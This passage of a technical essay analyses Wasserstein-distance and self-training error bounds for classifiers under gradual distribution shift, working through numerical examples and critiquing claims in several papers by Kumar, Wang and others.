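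In the two-step example, $J$ is 0 because the first coordinate works everywhere. The divergence is as large as it can be, since the two coordinates always agree on $P_0$ and always disagree on $P_2$. The bound is 1, which is also the frozen classifier's error rate. In the weekly example, half the divergence can't exceed the total variation, so if a tenth of the inputs move each week, the bound after five weeks could be as high as $0.55+J$, compared with 0.12 from $W_1$. It may be far lower, because many movements of the data don't change how often classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree.

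### The change that unlabelled inputs don't show

The Wasserstein bound has no separate term like $J$, but it too cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, because its distance covers labels as well as inputs. Suppose that under $P$ half the inputs are at $-1$ with label $-1$ and half are at $+1$ with label $+1$, and that $Q$ has the same inputs with the labels swapped. A classifier that was perfect on $P$ is always wrong on $Q$, yet no number of unlabelled inputs can reveal this change, or any other concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. The distance between the input distributions is 0, and so is the divergence. The joint Wasserstein distance is 2, and $J$ is 1 because any classifier that is right about an input under $P$ is wrong about it under $Q$. Both bounds therefore hold in this example but are vacuous.

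*Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025) states a lemma that is false as stated for any two distributions. It bounds the joint $W_1$ by the $W_1$ between inputs (or features computed from them) plus the average change in the label distribution at a given input. For a counterexample, suppose the correct label is always $-1$ at $-0.01$ and $+1$ at $0.01$. $P$ puts 99% of the data at the first point and 1% at the second, and $Q$ does the reverse. The inputs are about 0.02 apart in $W_1$ and no input has changed its label, so the lemma would limit the joint distance to about 0.02. The joint distance is actually about 1.96, because 98% of the mass has to change label.

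A valid version of this bound requires nearby inputs to have similar labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that if an input moves a distance $c$ between two steps, its label distribution moves by at most $L\,c$. If the inputs then shift by $\epsilon$ in $W_1$, the joint distribution shifts by at most $(1+L)\epsilon$. Under the same assumption, the paper estimates accuracy without new labels by using optimal transport to match each step's inputs to those of the previous step, back to the labelled data. Each new input takes the labels of the original inputs it traces back to, and the method compares these with the classifier's predictions. The error of the accuracy estimate is at most the sum of $L\epsilon$ over the steps, so it too can grow linearly with time.

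In the two-step example, this method traces $(1,-1/3)$ back through $(1,1/3)$ to $(1,1)$, assigns it the label $+1$, and so correctly estimates the error rate at 100%. Koebler and colleagues tested it on two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 2° a step for 100 steps. Its estimates stayed closer to the true accuracy than those of competing methods. Matching the newest data directly to the labelled data worked at first but later became very inaccurate, because after a large rotation the nearest labelled points may belong to the other class. But the method can't detect swapped labels either, because it would match every input to itself and estimate no change in the error rate.

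### Estimating the distance from samples

Even the input part of the distance is hard to measure. The obvious estimate, the Wasserstein distance between two samples, is too large on average. As the sample size $n$ grows, the excess shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension and at nearly the same rate in two. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the rate can be as slow as $n^{-1/d}$.

To see where this slow rate comes from, spread a distribution evenly over the unit ball and draw $n$ inputs from it. A ball of radius $r$ around one of them contains at most a share $r^d$ of the distribution, so at most a share $n r^d$ lies within $r$ of any sampled input. It follows that the average distance from a point of the distribution to the nearest sampled input is at least $\frac{d}{d+1}\,n^{-1/d}$, and no transport plan can do better than that. Two separate samples are on average at least as far apart.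 With 10,000 inputs in each, their estimated $W_1$ is therefore at least the following, even if nothing has shifted:

| Dimension | Smallest average estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

The true weekly shift in the invented example is 0.01. To reduce the estimation error in ten dimensions to that level, the operator would need about $4\times10^{19}$ inputs a week. Adding up 20 weekly estimates would also add up their errors, which is another reason to estimate the direct distance from the first week to the last. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, and how fast the error shrinks with more inputs depends on the dimension the data effectively occupy, which may be much lower than the number of coordinates.

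Data that cluster at two poles, as in the weekly example, cause a different problem. Suppose the classes are equally common and the poles are 2 apart. The share of inputs at each pole will differ between two weekly samples by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and the surplus inputs have to be matched to inputs at the opposite pole. This makes the estimated $W_1$ about 0.011, slightly more than the true weekly shift. The estimated $W_2$ is about 0.14, and $W_\infty$ is 2 unless the counts match exactly. For data like these, the error in $W_p$ shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2p)}$, so for $W_\infty$ it doesn't shrink at all. Measuring $W_\infty$ within each class, as the theory of self-training requires, avoids the mismatch in counts, but it needs labels, and a single outlier can still make $W_\infty$ large.

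There are several ways round the slow rate, and each of them measures something slightly different:

- **Sliced distances.** Project the data onto many random directions, compute the one-dimensional distance along each by sorting, and average the results. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. *Streaming Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) does this for data streams by keeping compact summaries of the quantiles. But projection shortens distances. In ten dimensions, if all the data move by 0.01 in one direction, the sliced distance is only about 0.0026, so it can't replace $W_1$ in the bound.
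- **Regularised distances.** Adding a penalty that spreads out the transport plan makes the computation much faster and the estimate more stable, at the cost of a bias that depends on the penalty. *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) is typical of current practice. With samples of 2,000 it computes $W_1$ exactly in two dimensions, and in higher dimensions it reports only a regularised $W_2$.
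- **Feature distances.** Feed the inputs through a neural network and compare the features in one of its later layers. The bound then needs only the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after that layer. If this part is a single linear layer with one output, the constant is just the length of its weight vector. The features can still have hundreds of dimensions.

One can go further and compare only the classifier's scores, which are one-dimensional. If each old score is matched with a new score from an example with the same label, the change in ramp loss is at most the $W_1$ distance between the old and new score distributions. The operator can't check this condition without labels.

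It also helps to measure the distance between two samples from the same distribution. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) draws 20 batches of 5,000 images from its reference data, measures each batch's distance from the whole, and divides later distances by the average of those 20. The resulting ratio shows whether a shift exceeds sampling noise, but it has no units, so it can't go into the bound.

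### Whether larger distances mean larger losses

A distance that gives no usable bound might still be a useful warning sign. Guan and Zhou tested this with a frozen model that classifies images of tissue as tumour or normal. They used images from three hospitals as the reference and images from two others, each with a different scanner, as new data. The Wasserstein distance was about 25 times the baseline at both new hospitals, but the model's ROC-AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the hospital where the model improved as at the one where it got worse. Although Guan and Zhou split each hospital's images into 20 batches, they tested only two shifts, so their results show that a large distance can be harmless but not how often it is.

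Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found something similar for models that forecast road traffic. They tested two frozen models on nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from one group of sensors to another. The forecasts stayed as accurate or improved in seven of the nine. In one dataset, the shift to weekends raised the error by up to 29%, although it had the smallest $W_1$ of the three shifts in that dataset.

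The large shifts were harmless because both models standardise recent readings before forecasting, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If every reading, past and future, rises by $b$, the forecasts rise by $b$ too and the error stays the same, while $W_1$ grows by $|b|$. A classifier that standardises the brightness of each image would similarly ignore a change in lighting. The weekend result doesn't violate the Lipschitz–Wasserstein inequality, because Bishi and colleagues measured $W_1$ between distributions of single readings, ignoring their order in time. The inequality needs the distance between distributions of whole inputs together with what the model has to predict.

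Work on other kinds of model gives mixed results. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on the output of different language models. The $W_2$ distance between text representations had rank correlations of $-0.37$ and $-0.32$ with the loss in ROC-AUC. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a useful warning sign would have a clearly positive correlation with the loss. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports shifts in income and hospital readmission data that changed the inputs without hurting accuracy. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.3% after four of eight equal increases in simulated drift, then fell to 77.4% after all eight. With 500 examples per step, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

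However, *TabMF* (2026), which measured distance between learned representations of whole datasets, found a rank correlation of 0.93 between that distance and lost accuracy across nine tabular prediction tasks. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and forecasting loss across datasets. Distances may therefore be better at predicting which of several datasets will see the largest drop in performance than which weeks will be bad in a single deployment. Operators need the second kind of prediction, for which the evidence is weaker.

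*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) reports consistently high correlations on six datasets between a Wasserstein distance and a different quantity, the coverage gap in conformal prediction. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the coverage gap is how far the actual rate departs from that target. The distance compares scores for how badly each true label fits the model. These scores can reflect concept shift because they use the true labels, which an operator monitoring unlabelled data doesn't have.

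Without labels, the closest substitute is the model's confidence. In Guan and Zhou's study, confidence fell in every batch from the hospital where performance dropped and rose in every batch from the other. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) shows that average confidence is a kind of Wasserstein distance between a model's output probabilities and a set of reference labels, but those labels come from the model's own predictions. On the rotating crescents, Koebler and colleagues found that confidence-based methods largely missed the decline. The two-step example shows how this can happen. The size of the classifier's score falls from 1 to 1/3 in the first step and stays there in the second. If the drift continues for a third step of the same length, every prediction is wrong even though the scores have the same distribution as at the start.

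## Predicting error when a classifier retrains on its own labels

In the two-step example, a frozen classifier goes from perfect to always wrong because each shift uses up part of its margin. Gradual self-training can prevent this by rebuilding the margin after every step. Kumar and colleagues analyse the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier $h_0$ on labelled data from $P_0$.
2. At step $t$, collect $n$ unlabelled inputs from $P_t$ and label each one with the prediction of $h_{t-1}$.
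3. Among all classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most $R$, choose the one with the lowest average ramp loss on these inputs and pseudo-labels. This is $h_t$.
4. Discard the batch and return to line 2 with the next distribution.

In the two-step example, the original classifier still makes no errors at $P_1$, so all the pseudo-labels there are correct. To reach zero loss, the new classifier must give the point $(1,1/3)$ a score of at least 1. With $R=1$, no linear classifier can do that while relying mainly on the second coordinate. Every linear classifier that meets this requirement also classifies $P_2$ correctly, with scores of at least 0.6 on the correct side. If the operator skips $P_1$ and self-trains directly on $P_2$, every pseudo-label is wrong, and the new classifier learns them perfectly.

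### One step in three moves

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues compares a classifier $h$, which has some average ramp loss $\varepsilon_P(h)$ on the old distribution $P$, with its successor $h'$, trained on $n$ pseudo-labelled inputs from the new distribution $Q$. It makes these assumptions:

- At least one classifier in the family has a low ramp loss on $Q$. Call the lowest one $\alpha^*$. A different classifier may be best at each step.
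- Within each class, no input has to move farther than $s$, and $s<1/R$.
- The class proportions are the same in $P$ and $Q$.
- The $n$ inputs are independent draws from $Q$, and their average squared length is at most $B^2$.
- Training really does find the classifier with the lowest ramp loss on the batch.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h')\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-sR}\,\varepsilon_P(h)+\alpha^*+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

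An early version of the paper covers only linear classifiers. The version that Kumar and colleagues published at ICML 2020 extends the result to any scoring function with Lipschitz constant $R$, provided the family of functions isn't too flexible for the sample size. The proof is nearly the same and short enough to follow with the numbers from the weekly example ($s=0.1$, $R=1$, a starting loss of 0.05, and $\alpha^*$ also taken as 0.05).

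If $h$ classified an input correctly with a margin of more than $sR$ before the shift, it still classifies that input correctly afterwards.

Most pseudo-labels are therefore correct. The share of wrong ones is at most $w=\varepsilon_P(h)/(1-sR)$, by the same argument that bounds a frozen classifier's error. In the weekly example, $w$ is 5.6%.

A classifier trained on mostly correct labels has a low loss against the true labels. The best classifier on $Q$ has loss $\alpha^*$ against the true labels. Replacing those with the pseudo-labels changes its loss on at most a share $w$ of the inputs, and by at most 1 on each, so its loss against the pseudo-labels is at most $\alpha^*+w$, or 10.6%. With unlimited data, training picks the classifier $h'$ with the lowest loss against the pseudo-labels, so the same bound holds for $h'$. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another $w$, so the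 loss of $h'$ against the true labels is at most $\alpha^*+2w$, or 16.1%.

The total is $\alpha^*+2w$, where $2w$ is the starting loss multiplied by $2/(1-sR)$. The factor of 2 is needed because, in the worst case, the new classifier reproduces every wrong pseudo-label and the rest of its loss is on inputs whose pseudo-labels were right. The denominator accounts for inputs that the shift pushes over the boundary. With finite data, the last term in the theorem accounts for the difference between the batch and the distribution it came from.

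### Repeating the step

Write $\beta=2/(1-sR)$ for the growth factor, and suppose the starting loss $\alpha_0$ is at least $\alpha^*$. Applying the theorem $T$ times gives a geometric series, which Kumar and colleagues bound in a corollary:

$$\varepsilon_{P_T}(h_T)\;\le\;\beta^{\,T+1}\left(\alpha_0+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The exponent is $T+1$ because the extra factor of $\beta$ makes room for the $\alpha^*$ that enters at every step. In the weekly example $\beta=2/0.9\approx2.22$. With unlimited unlabelled data, the limits are:

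| Week | Loss, from the corollary | Loss, theorem applied week by week | Frozen classifier's error rate, from $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.071 |

The corollary's bound becomes vacuous in week 3, and the week-by-week calculation does in week 4. For a frozen classifier, the bound from $W_1$ stays informative until week 68. In this example, then, the theory gives an operator no reason to prefer self-training, although this reflects the bounds more than the two methods themselves.

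The result is worse with 10,000 inputs a week. If $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term adds about 0.067 in a single step, which is more than the starting loss. The corollary gives 0.58 after one week and 1.3 after two. The operator would need about 450,000 independent inputs a week to reduce the sampling term to 0.01, and more if the inputs depend on one another.

Slower drift barely tightens the bound, because $\beta$ stays at 2 or more however small $s$ is, and a bound that starts at 0.05 and doubles every week passes 1 in the fifth week. Retraining less often tightens the bound more. If the operator retrains every five weeks, inputs may move by 0.5 between rounds and $\beta$ rises to 4, but the four rounds in 20 weeks multiply the starting loss by only 256, compared with about 8.6 million for 20 weekly rounds. With a starting loss of 0.001 and some perfect classifier available at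 each step, the bound after 20 weeks would be 0.26 on the five-week schedule and vacuous on the weekly one.

The bound stays constant only in the ideal case, where the starting loss is zero, the classes remain separable at the full margin, and unlabelled data are unlimited. Every term in the bound is then zero, so the loss stays at zero for any number of steps. The data may drift arbitrarily far in total, as long as they move by less than $1/R$ in each step.

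The theorem doesn't show that self-training can reduce error step by step under gradual shift, because its upper bound on the new loss is always at least twice the old loss. Self-training may still reduce error, but papers that use the theorem sometimes claim too much for it. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses pseudo-labels to keep malware detectors up to date, cites it as showing this step-by-step reduction. Malware is also a doubtful fit for the theorem's assumptions, because new families can appear suddenly and the share of malicious apps can change.

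### Errors that grow while the classifier stands still

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which error grows exponentially even with unlimited data, so the exponential growth is not just an artefact of a crude proof. The version here uses slightly different numbers from theirs.

Half of the data are negative and stay at $-10$. The other half are positive and sit at 1, 0.1 or $-0.8$. The starting classifier uses the input as its score, $h(x)=x$, so it misclassifies only the positives at $-0.8$. Every two steps, some positives move from 1 to 0.1 and then from 0.1 to $-0.8$. Each move covers 0.9, which is less than the margin of 1. The table gives the percentage of all data at each point.

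| Step | Positives at 1 | Positives at 0.1 | Positives at $-0.8$ (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 27.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

Retraining never changes the classifier. At step 1, the inputs at $-0.8$ have negative pseudo-labels, and $h(x)=x$ gives each a ramp loss of 0.2. The inputs at 0.1 have correct pseudo-labels and a loss of 0.9 each. The total loss is $0.05\times0.2+0.025\times0.9=0.0325$. Moving the boundary left until the inputs at 0.1 have their full margin would put the inputs at $-0.8$ on the positive side, against their pseudo-labels, and their loss alone would be 0.05. Moving it right would lower the loss at $-0.8$ but raise it on the far more numerous inputs at 1. So the old classifier is still the best, and at step 2 another 2.5% of the data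 cross its boundary.

The boundary stays put as long as the group at 0.1 is smaller than eight ninths of the group already mislabelled at $-0.8$. The more inputs are already mislabelled, the more can cross in the next round without moving the boundary. The number crossing doubles each round. A classifier with score $x+5$ would have had zero loss at every step, but nothing in the pseudo-labels would lead retraining to it.

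Kumar and colleagues put the middle group at 0.5 and the mislabelled one at $-0.1$. With those positions the classifier does move at the first step, because keeping $h(x)=x$ gives a loss of $1.15\,\alpha_0$ and switching to $x+0.5$ gives only $\alpha_0$. The new classifier then gets the inputs at $-0.1$ right, and the accumulated error disappears. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion, since the positions in the table avoid the problem. But the construction is delicate, because moving two points by less than a unit turns exponential error growth into complete recovery.

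The error in the example also grows much more slowly than the upper bound allows. With $s=0.9$ and $R=1$, the theorem allows the loss to grow by a factor of 20 per step, or 400 every two steps, while the error in the example grows by a factor of less than 2 every two steps. Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight, which is true in the sense that no bound under these assumptions can rule out exponential growth, but the analysis doesn't establish how fast that growth must be. They also thought it unlikely that a different algorithm would have a better bound, though Wang and colleagues later published a bound for gradual self-training itself that grows linearly with the number of steps.

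### Slower growth, and none

Repeated self-training can do harm even if the distribution doesn't change, but the damage is limited. Suppose 50% of the data are negatives at $-10$, and the positives are split between 0 (5%), 1 (4.9%) and 10 (40.1%). A classifier with score $x-0.001$ narrowly misclassifies the inputs at 0 and has a loss of about 0.05. It labels them negative, so the next classifier has to separate inputs at 0 from inputs at 1, which are too close together for both to have the full margin. The next classifier can minimize its loss on the pseudo-labels by misclassifying the slightly smaller group at 1. The score $x-2$ does this, and its true loss is 0.099.

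Repeating this argument would suggest that the loss can double every round. Kumar and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds without shift it is at most $(T+1)\,\alpha_0$. They define an unlabelled loss,

$$U(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(|h(x)|)\big],$$

which is the ramp loss that $h$ would have if all of its own predictions were correct. It is high when many inputs lie near the boundary, on either side. The proof combines three facts about it:

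- $U(h)$ is never larger than the true loss, because $|h(x)|$ is never smaller than $y\,h(x)$.
- A round of self-training on the same distribution never increases $U$. The new classifier has the lowest loss against the old one's pseudo-labels, which is at most the old $U$, and its own $U$ is lower still or equal.
- One round adds at most $U$ to the true loss.

So $U$ never exceeds $\alpha_0$, and each round adds at most $\alpha_0$. In the weekly example without shift, this limit reaches 0.55 after ten weeks and becomes vacuous in week 19.

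The second of these facts no longer holds under shift, because new inputs can drift towards the boundary between rounds and raise $U$ again. In the construction on the line, $U$ rises at every odd step, when a new group arrives at 0.1.

Errors need not accumulate if the data satisfy stronger assumptions. Kumar and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow round Gaussian distributions of equal spread, centred at $\mu_t$ and $-\mu_t$. The best classifier scores inputs along the direction of $\mu_t$. Each centre stays at least some distance $b$ from the origin and moves by at most $b/4$ per step. The learner represents its direction as a vector of length at most 1. At each step it chooses the vector with the lowest unlabelled loss among those within $1/2$ of the previous one. If the starting vector is within $1/4$ of the best one and unlabelled data are unlimited, the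 learner recovers the best classifier exactly at every step.

Because the shift is limited, the best direction moves by at most $1/4$, so it is always within $1/2$ of the previous classifier. The boundary halfway between two equal, round clouds has the fewest inputs near it, and no other direction in the neighbourhood has as low an unlabelled loss. The restriction to nearby directions matters because the opposite of the best direction has the same unlabelled loss but misclassifies nearly every input.

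A turn of $1/4$ is about 14 degrees. In 13 such steps the two classes could swap places, and the self-trained classifier would follow them, while a frozen one would end up wrong about nearly every input. The starting loss isn't zero here, because even the best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of inputs if each centre is two standard deviations from the boundary. But those mistakes are spread evenly on both sides of the boundary and don't shift it, whereas on the line they all fall on one side. Error accumulation therefore depends on where the wrong pseudo-labels are as well as how many there are.

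The Gaussian theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the unlabelled loss in each neighbourhood. Ordinary self-training is known only to lower that loss, and Kumar and colleagues do not show that the theorem extends to it.

### Why the recipe needs a limit on scores, hard labels and a bounded loss

Without a limit on $R$, self-training can reduce the training loss to zero by scaling up the scores, which leaves every prediction unchanged. If the smallest score in a batch is 0.01 in size, multiplying all scores by 100 gives every input the full margin relative to its own pseudo-label. With $R$ fixed, the only way to reduce the loss on inputs near the boundary is to move the boundary away from them. Limits of this kind, known as regularisation, usually matter most when data are scarce, but here they are necessary even with unlimited data.

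The pseudo-labels also have to be hard, meaning $-1$ or $+1$. If the classifier instead labels inputs with its probabilities, such as "70% positive", the usual loss for probabilities is lowest when the next classifier outputs the same probabilities. The old classifier already does, so training can leave it unchanged.

The ramp loss is needed because it never exceeds 1, whereas the more common hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-m\}$, keeps growing as an input gets farther onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Kumar and colleagues give an example in the plane. If 5% of the inputs are outliers, the main group of positives is at $(1,1)$, the outlying positives are at $(-0.5,\,19)$, and the negatives are mirror images. The starting classifier uses the first coordinate, so it mislabels only the outliers. The first coordinate of the main group then falls from 1 to $1/3$ and on to $-1/3$.

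At $1/3$, the pseudo-labels for the main group are still correct, and a classifier that switched to the second coordinate would classify every input correctly from then on. But the outliers have the wrong pseudo-labels and lie 19 units out. Under the hinge loss, their pull away from the second coordinate is $0.05\times19=0.95$, which exactly cancels the pull of the other 95% towards it. The classifier therefore doesn't change, and after the next shift it misclassifies every input. Under the ramp loss, disagreeing with the outliers' pseudo-labels adds only 0.05 to the loss, so the classifier switches.

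People rarely minimise the ramp loss because it is hard to optimise. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the hinge loss tends to work better for that reason, and their neural networks use cross-entropy, which also has no upper limit. They regularise the networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, instead of imposing a known limit on $R$. Their experiments therefore test the ideas behind the theorem more than the theorem itself.

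### Experiments on portraits, digits and forests

For the yearbook portraits, Kumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 labelled images from the earliest 2,000, then self-trained it on the next 14,000 in batches of 2,000 and tested it on the following 2,000. For the digits, they used 5,000 labelled images rotated by up to 5 degrees and 42,000 unlabelled ones, also in batches of 2,000, with the rotation rising steadily to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the network couldn't track it through the rotation. In every round of self-training, they dropped the 10% of inputs on which the network was least confident.

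The ICML version adds a third dataset, Cover Type, which Kumar and colleagues list in the abstract alongside the other two. The task is to predict the type of forest at a location from 54 features. They sorted the locations by distance to water, used the nearest 50,000 as the source and the farthest 50,000 as the target, and self-trained on the 400,000 in between. The shift is thus gradual in space instead of time. Accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, were:

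| Method | Rotating digits | Cover Type | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 31.9 | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 32.9 | 63.5 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled | 38.0 | 64.3 | 78.8 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 70.4 | 83.8 |
| Comparison classifier with true labels | 91.5 | 79.6 | 92.3 |

The pooled method uses the same unlabelled data as gradual self-training but does much worse, so the order of the data accounts for most of the gain. On the digits, gradual self-training closes 94% of the gap between the frozen classifier and the one with true labels, but it closes only about half of the gap on the other two datasets. On a synthetic task with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, it reached 98.8%, while the frozen classifier did no better than guessing. The Gaussians were not spherical, so the result doesn't depend on every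 assumption of the Gaussian theorem.

These errors grew far more slowly than the corollary allows. On the digits, the error rate rose from 2 or 3% on the source to 12% after 21 rounds, an average relative increase of 7 to 9% per round. The theorem's growth factor is at least 2, which over 21 rounds multiplies the starting loss by more than two million. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* states that earlier studies have confirmed empirically that leftover wrong pseudo-labels cause exponential loss of accuracy, but the 2020 experiments don't support this. Halving the batch size to 1,000, which doubles the number of rounds, left accuracy on the portraits at 83.8% and gave 90.4% on the digits. An operator who followed the corollary and retrained as rarely as possible would have gained nothing here.

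To test the ingredients, Kumar and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Rotating digits | Cover Type | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.8 | 73.5 | 82.6 |
| Soft labels | 44.1 | 63.2 | 80.1 |
| No regularisation | 45.8 | 70.7 | 76.5 |

The full method's scores differ from those in the main comparison because, for a fair comparison, these runs started from a source classifier trained without regularisation. On the digits, hard labels and regularisation are both clearly essential. The evidence is weaker on the other datasets. Soft labels lowered the score by only 2.5 points on the portraits, and their average on Cover Type is uncertain by 8.5 points either way. Kumar and colleagues add that soft labels may work well where the correct label is uncertain. Even without explicit regularisation, the networks did somewhat better than the frozen classifier, perhaps because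 neural network training already tends to produce simple solutions.

The prediction that more data can't replace regularisation held up well. In a separate test, the same digits turned by 3 degrees per step for 20 steps:

| Number of digits | Regularised | Not regularised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 93.1 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 91.7 | 53.6 |
| 20,000 | 87.4 | 55.1 |

Other details mattered less. Keeping the least confident inputs lowered accuracy to 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on the portraits. Training for 50% longer in each round left gradual self-training at 83.9% on the portraits but raised self-training on the target alone to 80.7%, so part of gradual self-training's apparent advantage on the portraits came from comparing it with undertrained alternatives.

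The method fails in two tests. In one, a version of the digits test that mixes in fully rotated images a few at a time, accuracy was only 33.5%. The margin is too small for a rotation of about 55 degrees, so the network labels the new images about as badly as a frozen classifier would. It then trains on those labels and has learned them by the time the next group arrives.

The other failure happened on real data. When Kumar and colleagues extended the portraits from 14,000 unlabelled images to 20,000, adding three rounds to the original seven, accuracy on the following 2,000 fell to 60.6%. Self-training on the target alone got 56.5% and the pooled method 57.4%. With two classes, none of these is far above guessing. The good results over seven rounds did not predict the poor results over ten. Kumar and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they show that the proportion of female students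 changes over the years, which violates the assumption of fixed class proportions. Hairstyles and photography may also have changed faster, making the shift between rounds too large for the margin.

More recent methods do better on the same kinds of data. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, report 97.0% on rotated digits, 87.6% on the portraits and 76.1% on Cover Type. Their training objective contains no pseudo-labels. One network learns how features change from each domain to the next, and another moves the labelled source examples along the same path, so the model can still be checked against true labels. This removes the feedback that drives the exponential bound, but it relies on each source example's label still being correct after the move, which can't be confirmed with unlabelled data.

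The improvement over the 2020 results is hard to measure exactly. For gradual self-training, Huang and colleagues list 83.8%, 82.6% and 73.5%, which match the runs that began from an unregularised source classifier. Measured against the main 2020 results instead, their gain falls from 13 points to about 9 on the digits and from 5 to about 4 on the portraits, but rises from under 3 to nearly 6 on Cover Type. The tests also vary. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting*, which shares several authors with the 2026 paper, the digits rotate by only 45 degrees and the portraits run to 2013.

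## The bound that grows linearly, and what it does not prove

On the rotating digits, the error rate of gradual self-training rose by an average of 7 to 9% per round, whereas the exponential bound allows the loss to double. Wang and colleagues tried to close this gap with a bound in which each step adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. Their theorem states that, with high probability, the loss after $T$ rounds of gradual self-training is at most

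$$\varepsilon_{P_T}(h_T)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{P_0}(h_0)+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

Here $O$ omits constant factors, and $\tilde O$ also omits powers of logarithms. The term $T\Delta$ is the path length. The term $T/\sqrt n$ accounts for learning from only $n$ inputs in each round, and $1/\sqrt{nT}$ shrinks as the total number of inputs grows. The theorem covers any Lipschitz loss and measures shift by $W_p$ for any $p\ge1$. It doesn't require fixed class proportions or steps smaller than the margin.

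In the weekly example, setting every hidden constant to 1 gives a bound of $0.05+0.20+0.20+0.002\approx0.45$ after 20 weeks, and the bound passes 1 in week 48. The real constants are larger, so these figures are only illustrative. The path length should be multiplied by 1.414, as for a frozen classifier. If each batch also added about 0.067 of sampling error, as in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, the bound would be vacuous by week 12.

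The logarithms can matter even more. For a neural network with $L$ layers, the full version of the theorem contains the term $\sqrt{(\ln nT)^{3L-2}/(nT)}$. After 20 weeks this term is 0.008 for one layer, 0.33 for two and 14 for three.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a claim about a single step. Let $h$ be the old classifier, and let $h'$ be its successor, trained on $n$ pseudo-labelled inputs from the new distribution $Q$. Wang and colleagues claim that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

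$$\big|\varepsilon_Q(h')-\varepsilon_P(h)\big|\;\le\;O\!\left(W_p(P,Q)+\frac{\lambda B+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $B/\sqrt n$ limits how well the family of classifiers can fit random labels on $n$ inputs. They call this the stability of self-training. Applying it $T$ times and adding up the right-hand sides gives the starting loss plus terms in $T\Delta$ and $T/\sqrt n$.

That sum always grows with $T$, but in experiments a moderate number of steps tends to work best. To explain this, Wang and colleagues treat the sequence as online learning, where a learner receives observations one after another. Theorems from that field bound a classifier's loss on the newest distribution by its average loss on all distributions so far, plus two terms. The first is the discrepancy, which is the largest amount by which any classifier's loss on the newest distribution can exceed its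 average loss. The second is a sampling term that shrinks as the number of observations grows.

In existing theorems, each distribution counts as one observation, so the sampling term is about $1/\sqrt T$ however large the batches are. Wang and colleagues count each input instead. In their description, inputs fill a buffer of size $n$, and when it is full, the classifier retrains and the buffer empties. The procedure is unchanged, but there are $nT$ observations, so the sampling term becomes $1/\sqrt{nT}$.

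This detour can't improve the bound. To bound the average loss of $h_T$ over all the distributions, the proof first bounds its loss on $P_T$ by adding up the single-step claim, and that loss is already the quantity the theorem is meant to bound. Averaging over the earlier distributions and then returning to $P_T$ only adds the discrepancy, which can be of order $T\Delta$, and the sampling term.

The choice of weights in the average shows the same thing. Wang and colleagues say that equal weights minimise their bound on the discrepancy, but putting all the weight on the newest distribution reduces it to zero. The average loss is then the loss on $P_T$, so the online-learning inequality adds no information.

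### Why the doubling example is no contradiction

In the example where inputs cross the boundary in ever larger groups, the error of gradual self-training grows exponentially even with unlimited data. This is compatible with a linear bound because the two results use different measures of shift. The exponential theorem uses the farthest that any input moves, which is 0.9 at every step. The linear bound uses $W_1$, which also depends on how many inputs move, and that number doubles every two steps.

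| After step | Share moved in each of the last two steps | Path length in $W_1$ | Error | Frozen-classifier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.045 | 7.5% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.135 | 12.5% | 0.24 |
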